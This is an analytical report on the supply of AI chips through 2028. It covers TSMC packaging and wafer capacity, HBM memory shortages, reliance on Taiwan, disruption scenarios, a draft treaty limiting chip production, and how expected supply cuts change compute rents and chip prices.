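In January 2026 JPMorgan expected TSMC to reach 115,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of the year (Deep News, *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support*, 2026). By July Mizuho Securities had raised its 2026 estimate from 120,000 to 140,000 (TechNews 科技新報, *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能*, 2026). A September summary of Taiwanese reporting gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028 (AsiaAI.FYI, *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage*, 2026). The 2027 figure of at least 200,000 is the weakest, because *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes it to "market chatter".

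These numbers are consistent with a single upward trend, from 130,000 or 140,000 at the end of 2026 to 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028. The remaining gap between the two 2026 estimates could come from different ways of counting the work TSMC outsources.

Annual output will be lower than the year-end rates suggest. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers during 2027, TSMC can package about 2 million wafers that year. A further steady rise to 260,000 by the end of 2028 would allow 2.8 million that year, or 39 per cent more. But "by 2028" may mean the start of 2028, in which case TSMC could package about 2.3 million wafers in 2027 and at least 3.1 million in 2028.

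TSMC can get packaging machines faster than it can build a new wafer factory. In mid-2026, the machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive, so TSMC could still order them in early 2027 and use some of them that year. But in July 2026 equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders, and Chen reported fears that the wait would delay deliveries.

Other companies can do some of the packaging. TSMC gives AI chips priority for CoWoS, so makers of conventional server processors have turned to ASE, SPIL and Amkor for a similar process, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Google and Amazon have begun to adopt Intel's alternative, EMIB, for some AI chips. EMIB connects chips through small pieces of silicon set into the circuit board beneath them. Wei welcomed the competition, because customers who find packaging elsewhere can buy more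 of TSMC's wafers.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have to increase HBM output quickly to keep up with demand. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) estimates that demand will more than double in 2026 and that SK Hynix will remain the largest supplier. It also forecasts that prices will rise sharply in 2027.

Making more wafers doesn't guarantee more usable HBM. Nvidia's Rubin uses a new generation, HBM4, and Nvidia has asked for about 11 gigabits a second through each connection. In March, Chiam and colleagues found that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were all having trouble producing enough memory at that speed, with Micron furthest behind. TrendForce reports that HBM4 production has since grown more slowly than planned, leaving the older HBM3e as the main type in 2026.

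HBM also needs far more factory space than ordinary memory because each bit takes about three times as much wafer area, or nearly four times as much for HBM4. The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of the memory bits customers want in 2026. At three times the wafer area per bit, it needs about 23 per cent of the wafers.

If demand for HBM doubles again in 2027 while demand for other memory stays the same, memory makers will need 23 per cent more wafer capacity in total, assuming a bit of HBM still takes three times as much wafer area as a bit of other memory. If all HBM takes four times as much, they will need 38 per cent more. Denser memory chips would reduce both figures. But memory makers are short of clean-room space, as is TSMC.

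Memory makers could produce more HBM by producing less ordinary memory, but they had little reason to in 2026, because ordinary memory had become about as profitable. Chip designers would probably have to offer a higher price for HBM in the 2027 contracts to persuade them to switch. Long contracts also limit how much capacity the makers can switch to HBM. Samsung has committed 70 per cent of its memory capacity until 2031, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

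JPMorgan expects the HBM shortage to last through 2028, with supply at least 10 per cent short of demand, according to *From "cyclical commodities" to "strategic core assets"*. The same paper reports that the bank raised its estimates of the HBM market's value for 2026 to 2028 by 17 to 21 per cent. Higher prices may account for part of that increase, so expected shipments may have risen by less.

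### Lithography machines

TSMC and the memory makers all depend on ASML for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. On TSMC's July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether TSMC's rivals might reserve the extra machines. Wei replied that a rival would also need the technology and customers' trust, and that bringing a new process into production takes about five years.

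Few of the machines that ASML delivers in 2028 will affect that year's chip supply. A machine delivered in January 2028 that took four months to install would start processing its first wafers in May, and those chips would reach data centres in January 2029. TSMC won't switch to ASML's next generation of machines until 2030, so its plans for 2027 and 2028 depend on getting more of the current type.

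In July TSMC told investors that it expected no bottleneck in its expansion. By October it was saying that equipment supply was tight, but that it had worked with suppliers well in advance. Tight supply makes a delay in 2028 somewhat more likely, especially if several chipmakers equip new factories at once.

### From wafers and memory to finished chips

HBM gives the simplest estimate of how many AI chips the industry can make. In their March report, Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 per cent fall in consumer device shipments would free 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand in 2026. Total demand that year was therefore about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.4 billion gigabytes, enough for about 15 million B300s.

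JPMorgan's forecasts are close to that. The bank expects Nvidia to ship 8.9 million Blackwell chips in 2026 and Google 4.5 million TPUs, or 13.4 million in total, before counting Amazon's and AMD's chips. The comparison is rough because some chips carry less than 288 gigabytes of memory. JPMorgan has raised both forecasts. It previously expected 7.5 million Blackwell chips, and in January it expected 3.7 million TPUs.

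For 2027 the bank forecasts 9.9 million Blackwell chips, an increase of only 11 per cent. It is unclear whether this includes Rubin. If it does, Nvidia's forecast of 75 per cent more revenue implies that revenue per chip will rise by more than half. If it doesn't, Rubin chips would be additional, and the total could grow much faster. Chip counts will become even less useful when Nvidia introduces Rubin Ultra, which carries about four times as much HBM as Rubin, because the same supply of memory will then be enough for only about a quarter as many chips.

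Chiam and colleagues estimate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers in 2026, or about 109,000, TSMC could make 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. That is 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer.

The Rubin figure of 6.4 seems low. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest pieces of silicon that TSMC can print, and a Rubin uses two, so a wafer with no defects would yield about 30. Defects explain some of the difference, and the estimate may also allow for the N3 processors and networking chips that go into the same rack. Treating 6.4 as a cautious estimate is safer than treating it as a physical limit.

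Those 0.7 million Rubins would also need packaging and about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, nearly 5 per cent of the 2026 total. A weaker phone market would free some memory too. A 10 per cent fall in consumer shipments would release about 11 billion gigabits, or 3 per cent of all memory demand. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the wafers used for that memory would yield enough HBM for only 1.2 million to 1.6 million Rubins. Chiam and colleagues expected a fall of 10 to 15 per cent, but thought it too small to end the shortage and believed that memory makers had already allowed for it.

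### Which part is scarcest?

The number of AI chips in use is limited by whichever is scarcer, the chips or the powered buildings to run them in. Suppose there are powered buildings for 100,000 chips. If suppliers can deliver 120,000, losing 20,000 doesn't reduce the number in use. If they can deliver only 90,000, losing 20,000 cuts the number in use to 70,000. A stall in chip supply therefore raises compute prices most when powered buildings have room for more chips than suppliers can deliver.

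After the packaging shortage of early 2025, a lack of data centre buildings with power became a major limit. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered the industry "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", with N3 wafers the biggest constraint and memory next. They thought the packaging shortage was easing, partly because TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its N3 wafers could fill.

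Packaging became tight again, or never eased as much as expected. In July Wei said TSMC's packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all still short in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity. A month later, TSMC was reportedly planning to charge up to 20 per cent more for CoWoS (三立新聞網, *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成*, 2026). Its CoWoS lines were still full in late November.

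Demand for conventional processors has probably contributed. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, need more of these processors, some of which compete with AI chips for N3 wafers and packaging. TSMC now has to decide how to divide its wafers between the two kinds of chip.

In late 2026, wafers, packaging and memory all limit chip supply, so more of one would help only until another ran short. Memory may stay scarce longest. CoWoS packaging capacity could double by 2028, but JPMorgan expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to be short throughout that year.

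Unfinished buildings still delay some customers, including those whose delays hurt Supermicro's sales. TSMC has sent its own staff to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, and it reported in October that the big cloud companies were well prepared. Even after allowing for shortages of power and money, it estimated that demand for chips exceeded supply and that the gap would widen in 2027. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but it would also bear much of the cost if its factories had too little work. Its view is therefore fairly good evidence that chips are scarcer than buildings across the industry as a whole, though not at every site.

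### Why suppliers expand cautiously

TSMC doesn't build everything its customers ask for. Wei said he believed what each customer told him, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Each customer may honestly expect to win a large share of the AI market, but they can't all succeed. TSMC therefore compares their requests with its own forecast, talks to the cloud companies that will buy the chips, and checks that data centres will have room for them.

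A factory is also expensive to leave idle. Suppose one costs $20 billion and loses its value evenly over five years, or $4 billion a year. At full capacity, it has revenue of $10 billion a year and spends $2 billion on materials and other variable costs, which leaves a profit of $4 billion after depreciation. If a moderate glut cuts output to 70 per cent of capacity and prices by 20 per cent, revenue falls to $5.6 billion and variable costs to $1.4 billion, which leaves a profit of only $0.2 billion.

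TSMC's customers lose much more from a shortage than TSMC does. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer and $3 million for a rack of 72 chips, the chips from one wafer go into about $270,000 of equipment. Assuming TSMC charges $20,000 for the wafer and keeps two-thirds as gross profit, it gives up about $13,000 by not making it. Customers would therefore like TSMC to build more factories than it would otherwise choose to. A higher wafer price would give TSMC more reason to build them, but Wei has ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold increases because they would drive customers out of business. Customers can instead take on some of the risk of building factories through deposits and purchase commitments, as Nvidia has done.

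Some suppliers may be right to fear a fall in 2028. Nvidia has raised its growth forecast to 75 per cent for the year to January 2028, but SemiAnalysis reportedly expects worldwide spending on AI chips to fall 28 per cent in 2028. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts in its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, so outsiders can't easily check the assumptions behind that number.

The two forecasts can both be right, because they cover almost entirely different years. If spending rose 75 per cent in 2027 and then fell 28 per cent in 2028, it would still be 26 per cent higher than in 2026. A fall of that size would reduce Nvidia's annual revenue from about $740 billion to $530 billion. It would come just as $88 billion of the supply commitments that Nvidia disclosed in July fell due and TSMC opened its second new N3 factory in Tainan.

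Spending can fall this much even while demand for computing grows every year. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power at the end of 2026 and suppliers add another 100 in 2027. If they add 72 units in 2028, 28 per cent less than the year before, the total still grows from 200 to 272. So if prices stayed the same and no old chips needed replacing, suppliers' sales would fall by 28 per cent if demand for computing grew by 36 per cent in 2028 instead of doubling again. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he told analysts in July that he wasn't sure whether there would be a dip before then.

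## What could stall chip supply, and how soon would data centres feel it?

A shortage of one component might cut deliveries of AI chips by a tenth, while a war over Taiwan could stop nearly all of them. The delay before data centres were affected would vary just as much. A ban on exporting finished servers could leave customers short within weeks, but if TSMC cancelled a factory it hadn't started building, the effect would take more than two years to appear.

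### How much comes from Taiwan

In late 2026, all of TSMC's N3 wafers came from Taiwan, as did the processors in Nvidia's Rubin and the newest Google and Amazon chips. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes an older generation of chips, including some of Nvidia's GPUs. The second, due in 2027, will make N3 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists the third and fourth as under construction.

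Chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan unless someone can package them elsewhere. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, note that these chips will have to go back to Taiwan for packaging until TSMC has advanced packaging running in the United States. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging, and ASE and SPIL, which do some of the rest, are also Taiwanese. Without Taiwan, Amkor and Intel would be the main companies left that could do it.

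Forecasts of Taiwan's share in 2030 differ mainly because they count different things. TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) gives the figures from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs. I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* gives a forecast for all advanced chips, and TrendForce has also reported investors' estimates for TSMC's newest generations.

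| What the forecast counts | Year | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips below 5 nanometres | 2030 | 85% | 15% |
| Chips below 5 nanometres | 2036 | 80% | 20% |
| All advanced capacity, every company | 2030 | 58% | Over 20% |
| TSMC's generations below 2 nanometres | 2030 | 70% | 30% |

The 58 per cent figure includes other companies' factories and probably older generations that the best AI chips no longer use. The 30 per cent figure covers only the newest generations, and Wei expects Arizona to reach it only after the whole site is complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. The ministry's figures are the most relevant to AI chips, though they date from before TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July 2026.

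US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's supply chain to the United States by the end of Donald Trump's presidency in January 2029. An analyst quoted in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* expected less than 15 per cent of TSMC's advanced chips to be made there by then, because the company's third Arizona factory would struggle to start mass production before 2029.

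### How much others could replace

Suppose Taiwan stopped making and shipping chips on 1 March 2027. The table gives rough estimates of what factories elsewhere could supply, as a share of the AI chips planned for each date.

| Time since the stop | Main sources outside Taiwan | Share of planned supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Arizona's first factory and early output from its second | 5–10% |
| 2 years | Both of those at full output, with a little from Samsung and Intel | 10–20% |
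| 4 years | Two more Arizona factories, Japan, Samsung and Intel | 25–45% |

The two-year range uses the analyst's ceiling of 15 per cent. The one-year figures are half as large because the second Arizona factory would have been producing for only six to eight months. After four years, TSMC's American factories might supply between 15 and 30 per cent, a range based on the ministry's figure and TSMC's own.

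The rest is an assumption about Samsung and Intel, which might add as much as 5 per cent after two years and 10 to 15 per cent after four. They couldn't help much at first, because designers would have to rework any chip meant for TSMC's process before either company could make it. Both could probably afford to expand. On TSMC's July call, Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan pointed to Samsung's large profits from memory and the US government's support for Intel.

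These estimates may be too high. They assume the Arizona factories could keep running without engineers and parts from Taiwan, and that Amkor, Intel and others could expand packaging as fast as wafer output grew. TSMC's first American factory, WaferTech in the 1990s, took four years to reach normal operation even with help from Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia suggests rebuilding the supply chain could take a decade, which is plausible for a full recovery but not for the first replacement chips.

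Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that hyperscalers should pay to make Samsung and Intel workable alternatives to TSMC before any crisis (summarised in Ray Data Co, 2026). He accepts that customers may get worse chips and service, but considers this a smaller risk than having too little capacity across the industry. His main aim is to make TSMC invest more by giving it competition. The same spending would also shorten the recovery if Taiwan's factories stopped.

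### Earthquake, blockade and war

An earthquake would probably cause a smaller loss than a blockade or a war. It can ruin partly finished wafers and stop production while engineers check the machines, but most of the factories would reopen. A blockade could last much longer, and undamaged chips could pile up in Taiwan. A war might destroy the factories or drive away the people who run them.

A blockade could stall Taiwan's chip production without targeting chips, because the island imports almost all its fuel and wafer factories need electricity day and night. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in July 2026 that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning and defended the supply chain's resilience, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*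 (2026). Stored fuel would delay power shortages, but the ministry's assurance is hard to apply to a blockade that lasted longer than the stocks.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick believe the AI race may give China a new reason to act against Taiwan. The United States has cut China off from many of the best chips, so China would lose less than the United States if Taiwan stopped making them. That advantage would shrink as TSMC's overseas factories grew, which could give China a reason to act early. They also note that Xi Jinping has told the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and that Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

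Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also give reasons to doubt that China will invade. Its economy is fragile, its military has little combat experience and has suffered corruption scandals, and its leaders may not believe that AI will bring a decisive advantage soon. An order to be ready also doesn't mean that China has decided to invade. They expect politics to matter far more than chips in any decision, and they don't estimate a probability. Thompson, reasoning similarly, would let China buy some American chips, including Nvidia's H200, so that it keeps an interest in TSMC's survival.

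A buyer still needs an estimate of these risks to plan with. Suppose it puts the chance of losing Taiwan's supply at 3 per cent a year, and that the loss would remove 90 per cent of new chips. That risk lowers expected supply by 2.7 per cent. An even chance of a 10 per cent memory shortage lowers it by 5 per cent. The memory shortage would then matter more to the buyer's central forecast, but only the loss of Taiwan could leave it with almost no new chips. No government keeps a strategic stock of chips for it to draw on, as many do of oil.

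### Memory, materials and energy

A failure at one of the three HBM makers could cause a much larger shortfall than the 10 per cent or so JPMorgan already expects. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. HBM scores 4,174, compared with 10,000 for a monopoly. Three makers with shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would produce that score. If those are the real shares, losing half the largest maker's output would remove about 28 per cent of the world's HBM, compared with about 11 per cent for either smaller maker.

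The supply of some raw materials is even more concentrated. Gallium production scores almost 9,800 because China produces nearly all of it, and rare-earth processing scores 8,100. China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets in 2025.

Akimitsu argues that price rises for such materials do little harm, because the materials make up so little of the final cost. Suppose a part costs $1,000 to make and contains $1 of a mineral. If the mineral's price rises tenfold, the part costs only $9 more to make. But if the mineral is unavailable, the factory can't make the part once its stock runs out. The size of the stall therefore depends on how many months of stock manufacturers hold and whether they can use a substitute. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters that found customers suffered most when a supplier made something specific that they couldn't easily replace.

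An energy shock could affect several steps of chip production at once. South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung have their main memory factories, imports most of its fuel, as Taiwan does. A shipping crisis that cut fuel supplies to both would reduce the output of processors, packaging and memory together. Adding up the estimated losses for each component would overstate the effect, because the scarcest component limits how many chips can be finished. If 20 per cent fewer processors and 15 per cent less memory arrived, chipmakers could still build about 80 per cent of the planned chips.

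### Export controls and tariffs

Export controls usually change where chips go rather than how many TSMC makes. Suppose the world produces 100 chips, of which 80 go to country A and 20 to country B. A new rule blocks 15 of the chips bound for B, and the seller sells them to A instead. A's supply rises by 19 per cent and B's falls by 75 per cent, while the total stays the same. The price of renting compute would tend to fall in A and rise in B.

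In June 2026 Taiwan was considering extending its restrictions on AI chip sales from blacklisted Chinese companies to all of China. The plan would also let prosecutors treat the diversion of servers there as a crime (James, 2026, *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*). Stricter enforcement would make chips scarcer in China and leave more for everyone else. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, already had to delay a model in 2025 because it lacked computing power, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick.

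The shift is rarely complete. Smugglers can move some chips back, and a company in B can rent chips that stay in A, which puts upward pressure on A's rents again. Rules on remote access, such as the US rule of November 2026, can therefore affect rents even if no chips move.

An export rule cuts total production if sellers can't find other customers, perhaps because they designed the chips for one country or because other countries lack data centres with the power to run them. Sellers are less likely to have this problem in a shortage. Controls on manufacturing equipment directly limit how many chips a country can make. American restrictions on lithography machines have made it harder for Chinese companies to produce advanced chips in large numbers, and TSMC hasn't had spare capacity to make up the difference.

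Tariffs also affect where chips are installed. A 25 per cent US tariff on a $3 million rack would add $750,000, raising the cost of the rack and its share of the building by 17 per cent, from $4.5 million to $5.25 million. A company that can build in several countries would put more of its racks where there is no tariff and serve American users from there. The total number of chips would fall only if higher costs led buyers to order fewer.

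### A negotiated limit

Governments could also agree to limit AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead the agreement, but no government has adopted it.

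The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a level that many existing models exceed. The 100-day run in the earlier example, at 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, would be 1,500 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of models that existed before the agreement could use up to 10²³ operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and owners could usually leave large data centres where they were. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work.

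Inspectors would monitor new chips from the wafer and memory factories through packaging, testing and assembly until installation. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Chip sales would normally go ahead between member countries but not to other countries.

The draft would let the United States and China agree an annual limit on chip production that leaves room to replace old chips and expand modestly. It doesn't require a cut in total production or suggest a number for the limit. If the limit let owners replace a fifth of 20 million H100-equivalents each year and add 5 per cent to that stock, factories could make 5 million a year, 62 per cent fewer than the 13 million sold in 2025. Compute might still become cheaper, at least at first, because the draft's ban on large training runs would free many existing chips to serve users.

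The main technical objection to the draft agreement is that it could be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more from their size and power use, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Smaller sites also become more dangerous as software improves. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a group of chips that was harmless when the agreement began might not be three years later. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which may be even harder to police.

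Inspectors would have to visit sites in person at first. Chips that could report reliably on their own use might take another two to five years to develop. Taiwan is a further difficulty because it makes most AI chips but can't join most treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

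The treaty would have large drawbacks. It would give up the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades, and impose losses on AI companies and financial markets. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. A reader who thinks the chance is much lower, or expects alignment research to succeed sooner, could reasonably reject this trade-off. Scher and colleagues also considered banning all new AI chips, which would be easier to enforce, but decided it would sacrifice too many useful applications. They acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign even the milder treaty.

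### Suppliers that stop expanding

Chip supply could also fall short because suppliers expect weak demand. TSMC's caution early in the AI boom contributed to the N3 shortage. New factories take two to three years to build, so Thompson estimates that even TSMC's much larger 2026 budget won't ease the shortage until 2028 or 2029.

TSMC showed few signs of repeating this in late 2026. It told investors in July that its spending over the next three years would be far higher than in the previous three. In 2025 and 2026 it was building or converting nine factory sections a year, up from an average of four. Wei said in October that customers were still raising their requests and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC plans around the progress of data centres, so widespread delays to them could still lead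 it to slow down.

Spending can fall quickly once an industry loses confidence. Listed American telecoms companies invested $47 billion in 1995, $121 billion in 2000 and only $49 billion in 2002, a fall of 60 per cent in two years. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that demand for digital communication kept growing after the crash. The comparison with AI is limited because many telecoms companies had borrowed heavily, while the largest buyers of AI chips are very profitable. Fibre-optic cables also remained useful for many years, whereas AI chips age quickly, so a pause in chip production would reduce the useful stock much sooner.

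An earthquake would cut chip supply without cutting demand, but if TSMC cancels a factory because customers have cancelled orders, both fall together and compute rents may not rise at all. If TSMC had underestimated demand, rents would rise later, and building the missing factory would take another two or three years.

### From the factory to the data centre

The delay depends on which step stops. The earlier schedule allowed four months to process wafers, four for packaging, assembly and testing, and three for installation. The wafer figure was an assumption, but it looks reasonable given that TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026. Wafers probably spend longer than that in production, because TSMC's accounts record a half-finished wafer at only part of its final cost.

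The next table applies this schedule to events on 1 March 2027. It assumes that the last two months of assembly take place outside Taiwan and that nobody has spare stocks.

| Event on 1 March 2027 | First month without new servers | First month without newly running chips |
|---|---|---|
| A country bans imports of finished servers | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| A blockade stops everything leaving Taiwan | May 2027 | August 2027 |
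| HBM makers stop deliveries | July 2027 | October 2027 |
| TSMC stops starting new wafers | November 2027 | February 2028 |

Cancelling a factory on the same day would take much longer to affect data centres. If the factory would have taken two to three years to build, its first servers would have arrived between November 2029 and November 2030.

To see how much computing each event removes, suppose that 20 million identical chips are running on 1 March 2027 and companies plan to add 1 million a month. Suppose also that no chips wear out and no other factory replaces the lost supply.

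| Chips running (millions) | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| TSMC starts no new wafers | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| Blockade of Taiwan | 20 | 25 | 25 |

When TSMC stops starting wafers, 11 million chips are already in production, in transit or waiting for installation, so data centres have only 3 per cent fewer chips than planned after one year. The shortfall grows to 30 per cent after two years. A blockade traps 6 million of those chips in Taiwan, which raises the shortfall to 22 per cent after one year and 43 per cent after two.

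An earthquake that closed the factories for a month and ruined half the unfinished wafers would reduce output by 3 million chips. No servers would arrive in July 2027, and only half the usual number would arrive from August to November. In March 2028 data centres would have 29 million chips, 9 per cent fewer than planned. Production would be back to normal by then, but the total would stay 3 million below plan unless TSMC found extra capacity.

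Spare stocks would lengthen all these delays. A company with two months of HBM in its warehouse could keep packaging chips for two months after deliveries stopped. If it expected a long interruption, it might use the stock more slowly, and customers would then notice the shortage earlier, but it would be less severe.

### Which cuts buyers would believe

Buyers may respond to an announced cut in chip supply long before server deliveries fall short, but only if they expect the cut to happen and last. A simple estimate of the lost supply is the announced cut multiplied by the chance that it lasts and by the share that rivals can't replace.

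Suppose an HBM maker with 22 per cent of the market says it will halve its output for a year, which would remove 11 per cent of the world's supply. If buyers think there is an even chance it will do so, and expect the other two makers to fill 40 per cent of the gap, they should expect to lose only 3.3 per cent of supply. If TSMC said it would halve its N3 output, and buyers saw the same even chance but expected rivals to fill only 5 per cent of the gap, they should expect to lose almost 24 per cent of N3 supply.

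TSMC's announcements are therefore unusually important. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain thought the company had become more open about its bargaining power on its October call. TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies, but insisted on running any such factory itself. 张 reports that Wei also said TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. A voluntary supply cut would contradict that statement, so buyers would probably not believe TSMC was making one until they saw cancelled machine orders or idle production lines.

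Buyers are more likely to believe a supply cut will last if it is hard to undo. A government can lift an export ban in a day, and buyers who expect a trade deal may wait instead of paying more. TSMC can restart idle lines, although the first new servers would still take eight months to arrive. Replacing a destroyed factory would take at least two years, even if engineers and machines were available immediately.

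A production limit under the draft treaty would be harder for buyers to judge. Once the United States and China had agreed it, neither could raise it without the other's consent, so ordinary lobbying in one country wouldn't be enough to lift it. But the factories would still exist, and chipmakers could start more wafers at once if either country left the agreement. Buyers would have to weigh that possibility before signing a five-year contract at a high price.

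## What happens to the price of compute when expected chip supply is cut?

News that fewer chips will arrive next year can change the price of a chip within hours, even though it doesn't change how many are running today. The purchase price depends on what buyers expect the chip to earn over the rest of its life. The rent for the current hour depends mostly on how many chips exist now and how much work people have for them, because computing time can't be stored for later use.

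### Owning a chip and using one

*The Measurement of Capital* notes that anything lasting several years has one value to a person who uses it for a year and another to its owner. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson linked the two values in 1967. According to *User Cost*, an encyclopedia entry, they started from the proposition that an asset's price should equal the present value of its future rents. Present value allows for interest, so at 10 per cent, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. The same reasoning applies to a company that uses its own chips, because it gives up the rent it could have charged someone else.

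Leaving out taxes, the equation in *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* becomes:

yearly rent = P × (r + d − g)

P is the purchase price, r is the yearly cost of capital, d is wear, and g is the expected yearly change in P. The rent has to cover interest on the money tied up in the chip, wear, and any fall in the market price. If the market price is rising, the owner gains and can accept a lower rent.

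A chip might cost $35,000, with r and d both at 10 per cent. Buyers expect its price to fall by 25 per cent a year because better chips are coming, so g is −25 per cent. The rent is then 45 per cent of $35,000, or $15,750 a year, which is $1.80 an hour if the chip is always in use. More than half of that rent compensates the owner for the falling price.

If buyers learn that the better chips aren't coming, g becomes 0. The rent is still $15,750, because the number of chips and the work for them haven't changed. But the rent now has to equal only 20 per cent of P, so P rises to $78,750.

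| Expected yearly change in price (g) | Purchase price if the rent stays at $15,750 |
|---|---|
| −25% | $35,000 |
| −10% | $52,500 |
| 0 | $78,750 |
| +10% | $157,500 |

The formula assumes that prices keep changing at the same rate forever, so the last row is not a realistic forecast. At g = +20 per cent, the formula would give an infinite price. When rents are likely to change a lot, it is safer to add up the expected rents year by year.

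The formula also doesn't determine whether the price or the rent will adjust. If Nvidia sold unlimited chips at $35,000, the price couldn't rise, and investors who expected chips to hold their value would keep buying until the rent fell to $7,000 a year, or $0.80 an hour. The price rises instead when buyers can't get more chips.

Nvidia may choose not to raise its own price that far. The gain then goes to whoever receives the chips, which gives customers another reason to order more than they need. They may resell some of those chips at a higher price. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, and that speculators hoarded the chips.

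### A halt over three years

In a hypothetical market, 100 identical chips each rent for $3 an hour in year 1. Suppliers plan to have 200 in use in year 2 and 400 in year 3. Customers would want exactly those numbers at $3, so the rent would stay at $3 under this plan. But at the start of year 1, everyone learns that no more chips will arrive.

The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. For larger changes, the calculation uses this formula:

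rent = $3 × (chips wanted at $3 ÷ chips in use)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

In year 2, customers would want 200 chips at $3, but only 100 exist. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the rent halves the number they want, so the rent has to reach $6. In year 3, they would want 400 at $3, so the rent has to reach $12.

The table also shows a case in which deliveries stay flat, so 100 chips arrive in year 2 as planned and another 100, instead of 200, arrive in year 3. The last column is the total rent for three years of full-time use, paid at the end of each year and discounted at 10 per cent.

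| Supply | Elasticity | Year 1 rent | Year 2 rent | Year 3 rent | Value of a chip in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | Any | $3 | $3 | $3 | $65,400 |
| Halt | 2 | $3 | $4.24 | $6 | $94,100 |
| Halt | 1 | $3 | $6 | $12 | $146,300 |
| Halt | 0.5 | $3 | $12 | $48 | $426,700 |
| Flat deliveries | 2 | $3 | $3 | $3.46 | $68,400 |
| Flat deliveries | 1 | $3 | $3 | $4 | $71,900 |
| Flat deliveries | 0.5 | $3 | $3 | $5.33 | $80,700 |

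In the halt at elasticity 1, a chip's value rises at once from about $65,400 to $146,300, although its rent is still $3 an hour. Under the user-cost formula, a year's rent equals the value the chip loses that year plus the interest on its price. If supply grew as planned, a chip would lose $19,745 of its value in year 1 and cost its owner $6,535 in interest. In the halt, it loses only $11,649 because its highest rents are still to come, but the interest on its higher price is $14,631. The total in each case is $26,280, which is a year's rent at $3 an hour.

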